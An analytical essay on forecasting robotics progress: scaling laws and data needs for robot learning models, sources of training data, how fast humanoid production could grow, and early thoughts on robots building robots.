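Factories are a partial exception because their surroundings are controlled. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors on floppy cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Handling floppy cables and inserting connectors have each long been difficult for robots. But a robot that can do only one fixed job must compete with conventional automation built for that job, which is usually faster and more reliable. Robots that can apply little of what they learn to new tasks could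 still do much of the repetitive work of making more robots, while people repaired the machines and set up new production lines.

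## Whether robot learning will improve as language models did

Language models became general largely because developers trained larger models on more text. If robots improve the same way, their poor performance in new situations may be temporary, and forecasters can extrapolate their progress from the data and computing power companies add. Robots could take much longer to become capable of most manual work if nobody can collect enough data, or if more data mainly makes them better at familiar jobs.

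### How developers train a robot model

The Chinese company Xiaomi describes the whole process in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026):

1. Xiaomi started with an existing model that had learned from images and text, and so could already recognise a shoe or interpret an instruction. It attached a smaller network that outputs movements.
2. People did everyday tasks using handheld grippers that recorded their movements. Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, and another AI model described what changed in each clip. The robot model learned to predict the movements that would bring about each change.
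3. The model then trained on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, paired with the kind of instructions a user would give.
4. To learn a new job, such as refilling a printer with paper, it trained on a few hours of examples of that job.

With an average of nine hours of examples for each of four new jobs, the robot succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time with the same examples.

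Some developers start from a video generator instead. Their models, called world-action models, predict how the scene will look next and how the robot should move.

Steps 2 to 4 rely on imitation. The model predicts the next short stretch of movement, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the demonstrator did. Imitation has two weaknesses. The robot tends to copy the demonstrator's pace, and a small mistake can take it into a situation that no demonstration covers.

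Reinforcement learning can help with both. The robot practises, a person or program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The robotics company Generalist AI used it for GEN-1, a model released in April 2026. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for the previous model, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The company changed several other things too, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice.

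### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its data, computing power or number of parameters. Sartor and Thompson looked for such laws in a 2024 meta-analysis of robotics research, before companies had published results from hundreds of thousands of hours of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, gives this one:

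L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error, which measures how far the model's movements are from those in the recordings. D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The larger α is, the faster the error falls as data is added. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the error by about 21% (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79), and halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. If α is 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data.

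Generalist AI reports that this pattern held for every task it measured, across industries such as clothing, logistics and electronics. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. The company can use the formula to estimate how much data it needs to reach a given error, but not how low the error must be before a robot can button a shirt.

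Lower prediction error is a different kind of progress from higher success on trained tasks or transfer to new ones, though people often confuse it with them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports results on all three. Xiaomi pretrained versions of a model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of recordings, because it lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment with all 100,000 hours. Prediction error fell as the data increased. Xiaomi then gave every version the same robot training and tested it on four chores, such as putting away shoes, with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

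| Hours of pretraining recordings | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The robot training data included these chores, so the results show transfer to new places but not to new tasks. A benchmark of simulated kitchens tests both. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80% of attempts at simple tasks from its training, 57% at multi-step tasks from its training, and 32% at new multi-step tasks. On the new tasks, the best earlier model in the comparison succeeded in 15% of attempts, and π0.5 in about 1%. Transfer is improving quickly but is still far behind performance on familiar tasks.

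The table also allows a rough estimate of how much data a robot might need to become reliable. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell by about a fifth with each doubling of the data. If that continued, reducing failures to 1% would take about fifteen more doublings, or roughly 800 million hours. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far from three data points, and companies can also use larger models, practice and task-specific training. But it shows how a robot could improve steadily for years and still be unreliable.

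### Why robot models use so little computing power

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computing power of frontier models in other fields. Its researchers collected 26 models that developers had tested on real robots, fitted a trend to the 14 that had ranked among the largest of their time, and compared it with the frontier trend in August 2025. Some important models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, were left out because the researchers couldn't estimate how much computing power they used.

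Most of the 1% is computing power used to train the language or vision models inside robot models, which Epoch included in its count. The largest training effort specific to robots used about 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the frontier figure.

One explanation is that robot developers don't have enough data to make use of more computing power. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train far larger language models, so they could presumably afford to spend more. Epoch concluded, partly from talking to robotics experts, that a shortage of data is a key constraint, and said hardware may be another.

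Xiaomi also concluded that data was the main bottleneck, because prediction error fell more with extra data than with a larger model. Its robot tests suggest that model size mattered too. Increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters raised success in unfamiliar places from 61% to 79%, about the same gain as training on eight times as much data.

The gap could also allow a sudden jump. If developers had enough data, they could quickly use a hundred times more computing power, since the chips and the methods for training huge models already exist. Epoch calls this a compute overhang. By its estimate, the computing power used to train robot models grows about 4.5-fold a year, so closing the gap all at once would equal three years of growth.

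An experiment from November supports this possibility. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot model around a general model with 552 billion parameters, far larger than the ones robots normally use. It succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations, while a version with 2 billion parameters succeeded 85.6% of the time with 50. The larger model typically took 216 milliseconds to produce a short sequence of movements, so its size didn't make it prohibitively slow. A larger general model can apparently replace some robot data, as Michael suggested.

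The two explanations are compatible. Data may be the main constraint now, and progress may speed up sharply once it eases. Forecasters who accept both can still disagree about when the constraint will ease.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He calculated that a person would take about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large AI model. That figure is plausible. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is a realistic amount of training text for a large language model.

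The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which a group of operators had collected in just under a year. At that pace, matching the language data would take 100,000 years. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, also estimates that the largest public robot datasets are about 100,000 times smaller than the collections behind leading AI models. Goldberg was on Fu's dissertation committee, so the two estimates may not be independent.

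In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. He did not expect humanoids to become surgeons or butlers within ten years.

His calculation assumes that nobody collects data faster, but companies already do. Two months after his article appeared, Generalist AI had 270,000 hours (31 years) of data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, it had over half a million hours. The table shows how long it would take to collect 100,000 years of data (about 877 million hours) at different rates.

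| Rate of collection | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week | About 1,700 years |
| Total doubles every year, starting from 500,000 hours | About 11 years |
| Total doubles every five months, starting from 500,000 hours | About 4.5 years |

The company's total hours nearly doubled between November and April. But adding a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced almost the same increase, so the increase is not evidence of exponential growth.

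Making the recordings varied enough would be harder than paying for them. If an hour of recording cost $10, a figure invented for illustration, 877 million hours would cost less than $9 billion, under a tenth of what the world spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. But even a huge number of recordings of towel folding would teach a robot very little about plumbing, and Generalist AI found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than the number of hours.

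Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. They may need less, because they start with general models that can already recognize a cup, and because an hour of video contains much more information than an hour of reading. Goldberg expects them to need more, because he thinks physical skill is harder to learn than language.

### Robot fleets and recordings of people

Teleoperation provides the most directly useful data, because it records exactly how a robot moved. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours of this data from nine kinds of robot, and performance was still improving at that amount. But collecting each hour occupies an operator, a robot and a workspace.

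Recording people is cheaper than collecting robot data. Generalist AI pretrained GEN-1 entirely on data from people wearing recording devices, then gave it about an hour of robot data for each job. Across three jobs (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), average success was 19% without pretraining, 64% with the company's previous model and 99% with GEN-1. This is strong evidence that recordings of people can help robots become reliable at particular jobs. The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

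Ordinary video is cheaper still, but software has to estimate how the hands moved. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with robot data by pretraining one copy of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then training both on 15 robot tasks. The copy pretrained on human video had about 6% less prediction error on those tasks and 20% less on 25 new ones. On the new tasks, error kept falling as the researchers added human video, while adding robot data made no consistent difference.

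Ma and colleagues think this is because the video was more varied. It was also denser, with about 45,000 separate sequences of movement in a hundred hours, compared with 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data.

However, they measured only prediction error on the new tasks. Their trials on a real robot covered three tasks it had been trained on, and compared a model pretrained on human video with one that had no pretraining on human or robot data. With unfamiliar objects, the model pretrained on video succeeded 90% of the time and the other never succeeded. This shows that human video is useful, but not that it is better than robot data for teaching a robot a new task.

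Human video may help least with the skills that are hardest for robots. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting the wrist's path fell by 10–20%, depending on the model and the robot, but finger errors did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that software can't track fingers precisely enough, and that a robot hand needs different adjustments from a human one to keep hold of an object. This fits Brooks's argument that video leaves out much of the information needed to control a hand.

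Success in simulated kitchens rose by less than six percentage points in the same experiment. With 240 attempts at each level, a difference that small could be due to chance. In Fu's experiment, pretraining on human video raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 62% to 70% and made no real difference on trained ones, but 70 attempts with each model are also too few to be sure.

Human and robot data may work best together. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kareer and others, some of whom also worked on π0.5. The paper found that models learn more from human video if they have already trained on varied robot data.

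### Simulated and generated data

Simulation has worked well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with different bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The policy could then control real robots without further training.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate, because the result depends on friction, slight bending and exactly where two surfaces touch. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot can therefore learn the wrong movements from a simulation that looks perfect.

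Fu describes a way to avoid simulating these forces. Someone scans the objects and films one demonstration done by hand. Software then works out how the objects moved and renders a robot moving them in the same way, with many different starting positions and backgrounds. After ten minutes of preparation, one graphics processor produced demonstrations 27 times as fast as a person steering a robot. But somebody still has to demonstrate each task, and the tests used only object positions like those in training.

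Simulation may also be useful for showing a trained robot what to do. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes giving the company's newest model a demonstration recorded in a simulator. A real robot then did the task, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

Developers can also train robots on AI-generated video. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Cosmos video models produced some of the training data for its humanoid model GR00T N1. Epoch estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, some thirty times as many as the largest robot-specific training effort. Generating video can therefore turn plentiful computing power into scarce data. If it works well, the compute overhang could start to shrink before anyone has collected hundreds of millions of hours of real recordings. But video generators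 can also get contact and friction wrong, and even a realistic video of a hand turning a key doesn't show how much force to use.

### Learning from robots at work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots in commercial use. A company builds a robot that does one job well enough to sell, records it at work, and uses the recordings to improve it and teach it related jobs. Better robots attract more customers, whose robots generate more data. Goldberg would combine machine learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a safe path for a robot's arm, to make the first robots dependable enough.

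Goldberg gives two examples of robots that collect data as they work. Data from carrying passengers has helped Waymo's self-driving cars learn to merge onto motorways. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which the company used to develop a machine that stacks parcels.

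Those 22 years are a modest amount of data, since Generalist AI could collect as many hours in about five months by recording people. But the amount of data from working robots grows with their number. If 100,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 730 million hours a year, enough to close Goldberg's gap in about fourteen months. With 10,000 robots, it would take twelve years.

Robots need data to become useful, but they must be useful before anyone will buy enough of them to collect it. This loop could make progress either very fast or very slow. The first robots to sell well will probably do repetitive work, so much of the data they collect will be repetitive too. A parcel-sorting robot handles a huge variety of parcels but collects no data on fixing a leaking pipe. So a forecaster who expects the loop to close the data gap soon must also expect companies to move robots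 into new kinds of work quickly.

### What a fast forecast needs

Lower prediction error alone can't justify a forecast that robots will soon do most manual work. Companies can reduce this error with more data and computing power, but the experiments with human video show that a lower error doesn't reliably indicate how often a robot will finish a job.

Some forecasts of a fast robotics takeoff require only that robots succeed more often at the tasks they are trained on, since robots that transfer poorly to new tasks could still do much of the repetitive work of making more robots. If GEN-1's results extend to factory operations, a factory owner would need only about an hour of robot data for each operation.

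To do most manual work soon, robots would also have to transfer their skills to new tasks, or at least learn new tasks from very little data and training. The best evidence that they might comes from GEN-1.5, which Generalist AI tested on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and no further training, it succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of data and very little training, it succeeded 83% of the time.

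Suppose an occupation consists of 1,000 short tasks. At nine hours of data per task, as in Xiaomi's experiment, teaching a robot the whole occupation would take 9,000 hours of demonstrations, or about four and a half working years. At one hour per task, as with GEN-1, it would take half a year. At five minutes, it would take two weeks, and companies could teach robots most occupations within a few years, one after another. Robots would then not need to do work they had not been taught.

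Reliability is the weak point in that argument. A robot that succeeds 83% of the time at each task will complete ten in a row only 16% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. GEN-1 reached 99% on jobs its developers chose, for which it had an hour of robot data and extensive further training. People who expect fast progress can point out that one-shot learning at 59% would have seemed out of reach a few years ago. Those who expect slow progress can reply that self-driving cars also learned the basics quickly, and that no robot has yet reached 99% on a job it has only just been shown.

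## How fast robot production could grow

Suppose that robots able to do most manual work already exist, and that people still run the factories that make them. How soon the robots change the economy then depends largely on how many companies can build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Getting from there to 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of cars the world makes, would take

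log₂(100,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 12.6 doublings.

If yearly production doubles every six months, that takes about 6 years. With doubling every year, it takes about 13 years, and with doubling every three years, about 38. The starting figure matters much less. If the world had really made 32,000 humanoids in 2025, each of these times would be only one doubling period shorter.

### Converting the car industry

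The quickest way to expand might be to use factories that already exist. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated in 2025 how many robots the car industry could make if it stopped making cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. If each weighs 1,500 kg, that is 135 billion kg of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that half of the capacity would be lost in the conversion:

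135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

or roughly a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years, because car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

If car companies can't or won't convert their plants, Todd expects production to take much longer to reach a billion robots a year. Starting from 10,000 a year, it would take about 17 years if production doubled every year. Tesla's car production at least doubled in many years. Todd treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound. At that rate, it would take 44 years.

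Nobody would buy a billion robots a year at $100,000 each, which is roughly what Todd says a humanoid cost, so he also estimates how the cost would fall. An experience curve describes the fall in unit cost that comes with each doubling of cumulative production. For solar power the fall was about 20%, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Todd uses 20%. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, a robot would cost

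$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700,

which is about what it costs to make a car. (He counts doublings of yearly production, but cumulative production grows at the same rate if growth is steady.) The result depends heavily on the 20%. With a 5% fall per doubling the robot would still cost $60,000, and with a 40% fall it would cost $600.

Todd thinks a humanoid robot could eventually cost about $2,000, because it needs only a tenth of a car's materials. His estimate includes a factor of two in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. Running a robot would then cost well under a dollar an hour. He expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year if they can replace human workers.

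The weak point is the conversion by weight. One reader of Todd's article objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on a region of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader also argued that robots are much harder to make than cars, because they have many joints that must fit precisely and be calibrated together. The reader compared them to medical robots and chip-making machines, which cost millions of dollars and are still assembled largely by hand, and expected scaling up to take 20 years. That comparison now looks too pessimistic, since two Chinese companies have each built about 20,000 humanoids. The point about suppliers is stronger, and it can be checked part by part.

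### Growth before any surge in demand

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
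| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

They warn against relying on the six-month figure. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand could disappear before the robots become useful to employers. Still, humanoid production has grown faster than production of many other products at a similar stage, without much investment in automated production lines.

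Four-legged robots are a better guide, since people buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and a basic model now costs about $1,600. Robotic arms, the oldest type, show how growth can slow once a market matures. If humanoid production doubled only as often as arm production does, it would take a century to reach 100 million a year.

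### What wartime production achieved

Useful robots would attract far more money than today's humanoids do. To see how production responds to a sudden surge in demand, Denain and Rivière compared how fast output of several products grew before and after a war caused such a surge. A 2 in the middle columns means that output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
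|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. They then multiply each robot type's current annual growth by the ratios in that range. For example, production of four-legged robots has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every five months. The full range of doubling times is 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

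Six cases are not many, and a surge might add a fixed amount to growth instead of multiplying it. Denain and Rivière don't know whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Machines that could do most manual work would be worth more than anything in the table, so companies would try harder to remove each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Even with lavish government funding, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

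### Factories and gears

A surge in orders can't raise output much until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. A new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries, but a company there can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

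Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take some 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Those numbers are small for the world economy, but they depend on a production target that nobody has met. The American company Agility Robotics plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year in its RoboFab factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 6,000, and it currently makes between 150 and 500. However, their assumed output per square foot is about the same as that of car plants.

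Parts are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière compared world production of each part with the number a robot needs. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful enough for a hundred times as many robots. Precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The fairly basic design in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that bear a lot of weight, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

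3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, since the world makes about 2 million reducers and each robot needs four. Strain wave gears, the compact kind used in wrists and fingers, would limit it to 1 million, torque sensors to 1.25 million, and servo motors to about 4.5 million. These figures assume that robot makers could buy the entire world supply. Other industries also need these parts, so the actual limits today are lower.

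Better hands would lower the limits on humanoid production further by requiring more reducers. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If every humanoid needed three times as many reducers, the limit would fall from 500,000 robots a year to about 170,000. However, robots may not need such elaborate hands for their first large markets, such as warehouses and light manufacturing.

Suppliers can also make more reducers. Unlike computer chips, reducers don't need clean rooms, and their tolerances are micrometres rather than nanometres. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

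These figures show that estimating by weight can miss large shortages of specific parts. A billion humanoids of this design would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current production. Even batteries would become scarce, because a billion robots with 2 kWh batteries would use everything the world's battery factories now make in a year. Todd's figure supports the claim that the world has enough metal and factory space more strongly than the claim that it could make a billion robots within five years.

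### A demand surge at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to ask what the yearly rate of humanoid production could be at the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that by the time of the surge, growth in production will have slowed to a doubling every nine months and output will have reached about 200,000 a year.

They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would probably require simple hands, and things would have to go unusually well, especially with reducers. Their wartime ratios alone would give 10 to 30 million, but manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories.

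The lower range is cautious. If production kept doubling every nine months, without any surge, it would double four times in those three years and reach 3.2 million. The range therefore allows for a slowdown in growth even if demand is strong.

Denain and Rivière give a central estimate of 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030. Robotic arms matter more for factories, and their production starts from a much larger base. If arm production followed its current trend until the end of 2027 and then doubled every 10 to 16 months, it would reach 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030.

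Their calculation assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything. It also leaves out robots helping to make robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves.

### What companies had built by late 2026

Humanoid production has so far kept growing rapidly. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). At that rate, shipments double about every five months. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, found growth of close to 300%, or a doubling about every six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

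The counts differ by a factor of two. The highest comes from the head of a Chinese industry group, who said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
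| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| National humanoid robotics industry group | China | Over 40,000 |

The industry group did not explain its method, so we can't compare its figure with an earlier report that China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025. Some of the differences probably come from how "humanoid" is defined, since some companies also sell half-size models and wheeled machines with a human-like upper body. In a long-range forecast, a twofold difference in the starting figure shifts the date by only one doubling time.

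Company figures also require care. 廖, citing Unitree's listing prospectus, reports that the Chinese company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. By August 2026 it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that its rival AgiBot announced a total of 20,000 by September. UBTECH, a third Chinese company, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, although by the end of the year it could make more than 6,000 a year.

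Revenue gives a rough idea of prices. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in 2025, or roughly $114,000 per robot, which is close to Todd's figure. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly $300 million, and it says it shipped 9,700 humanoids, which would mean at most about $31,000 per robot. But AgiBot also sells smaller models, so the gap doesn't show that humanoids follow an experience curve. Testing that would require data on the cost of similar robots over several years.

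IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030. If shipments in the second half of 2026 only match those in the first, its forecast implies that they will double about once a year from now on, half as fast as they have recently. The forecast is also only half the low end of the range that Denain and Rivière call "clearly achievable", though IDC doesn't assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work.

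Tesla has promised far more robots than it has delivered. It designed a production line in Fremont, California, to make a million Optimus robots a year, and aims eventually to make 10 million a year on a second line in Texas, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. In a July filing, Tesla listed both lines as under construction, gave no capacity for either and noted that installed capacity is not the same as current production. Tesla's (2026) third-quarter production figures included cars and batteries but no robots. In its October results, Tesla described Optimus production as an early ramp-up and again gave no capacity, as 易 points out.

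The best information about Tesla's output comes from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which reported a roughly tenfold increase in recent months. According to Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Even 300 a week would be about 16,000 a year, as many humanoid robots as the whole world made in 2025. But Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection, and they are not the version it plans to sell.

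Tesla's managers were aiming for more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000. In October Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that reaching 20,000 would take at least a year and that outside customers would get their first robots around the end of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Going from 300 to 20,000 a week takes about six doublings, so output would have to double every two months to get there in a year.

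Tesla's experience is also a small test of Todd's idea, because the Fremont line occupies the space where Tesla built the Model S and Model X until May 2026. Within about three months, Tesla was making hundreds of robots a week. But it won't reach the full rate before October 2027, about 17 months after the last cars, and the delay comes from the robot rather than the building. 易 reports that an Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that production can grow only as fast as the slowest part to scale up. The design is still changing, and a Tesla engineer named the hand and custom gears among the hardest parts. At a million robots a year, the line would need twice the world's present supply of planetary reducers if Optimus used as many as Denain and Rivière's basic design.

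### Why the forecasts differ

Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, expects production to grow much faster than any of this suggests. Replying to Todd, he guessed that the world could be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Lee, interviewed alongside Cotra, said it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots that are easy to repair. The table shows how quickly production would have to double in each forecast.

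| Forecast | Starting point | Result | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, with superintelligence in charge | 10,000 a year | 1 billion a year after about 1 year | About 3 weeks |
| Todd, converting car plants | 10,000 a year | 1 billion a year within 5 years | Under 4 months |
| Denain and Rivière, "plausible" | 200,000 a year | 5–10 million a year after 3 years | 6–8 months |
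| Denain and Rivière, "clearly achievable" | 200,000 a year | 1.5–3 million a year after 3 years | 9–12 months |
| Todd, without car plants | 10,000 a year | 1 billion a year after 17 years | 1 year |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | A working prototype | 100 million to 1 billion robots in use after 10–20 years | 8–20 months |

Lee's doubling time assumes, for comparison, that about 20,000 robots exist at the start. On that basis, his forecast is not especially slow. Production might reach 7 million a year three years after a surge in demand, which is in the middle of the plausible range. If it then doubled every year and few robots wore out, 100 million would exist about six and a half years after the surge. Lee's forecast of ten years is not far from that. His main disagreement with people who expect a fast robotics takeoff is still about capability.

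His condition that the robots be easy to repair also affects how many can be working at once. Musk said Tesla still has to make sure that an Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. If each robot lasted only a month, a factory making 20,000 a week could keep at most about 87,000 working, compared with 5.2 million if each lasted five years.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on whether superintelligence runs the factories. He first considered a world without it, where people want robots as badly as governments wanted weapons in the Second World War. By his reading, production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that robot production could rise tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. In 80,000 Hours' *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), he suggested that superintelligence could manage the expansion about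 five times as fast as wartime America did, which would shorten the five years to one.

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, bases its robot economy on the same reasoning. In the scenario, an AI company buys or teams up with car factories and converts them to make humanoids, mining robots, construction robots and machine tools. Superintelligent AI directs millions of workers, many of them unskilled. Making machine tools partly addresses the objection about precision parts, because suppliers need these tools to produce more reducers.

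As Todd pointed out in reply, tenfold annual growth for five years is more optimistic than wartime history supports. In Denain and Rivière's table, US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate going from 10,000 to a billion would take about eleven years. But if superintelligence makes everything happen five times as fast, it would take a little over two. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore depends much more on the fivefold speed-up than on the history.

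Nobody has measured that speed-up. Todd guesses it would be between two and ten times, which would cut the eleven years to between about one and nearly six. Kokotajlo argues that companies have increased the computing power they use to train AI about threefold a year in peacetime with humans in charge, so superintelligence in a wartime economy should do much better. That growth is some evidence that a complex industry can expand quickly, though it started with chip factories that already worked.

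Denain and Rivière think people could build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months at the fastest. To be five times as fast, superintelligent AI would have to get one built, equipped and running in five to eight weeks, and do the same for the factories that make the gears. Better planning could remove a lot of waiting, and AI could coach new workers from their first day. But someone would still have to deliver and install the machines, then run them long enough to find out which parts break.

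## How fast robots could build more robots

If robots ran factories instead of people, each generation of robots could help build the next, which would start the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. They and Binder estimate that the stock of machines would at first double about once a year. Under different assumptions, doubling could easily take two or three years. All of these estimates start from the point where machines can already do all the work.

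### Why one robot can't copy itself

A humanoid robot might be able to assemble another from parts, but it couldn't make the parts. The gears come from a gear-cutting machine, which comes from another factory, which needs steel, electricity and a building. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a whole set of factories to reproduce together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the same process for computer chips. Robots would mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, and AI trained on the extra chips would design better robots.

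Automating only final assembly would achieve little. If robots took over every humanoid assembly line but people still made the gears, the world's current supply of planetary reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 basic humanoids a year. Robots can keep speeding up their own production only if they expand every industry that the others depend on.

### Two payback calculations

A simple way to estimate the speed of the loop is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its purchase price. Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do any physical job and cost about as much as today's humanoids. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow.

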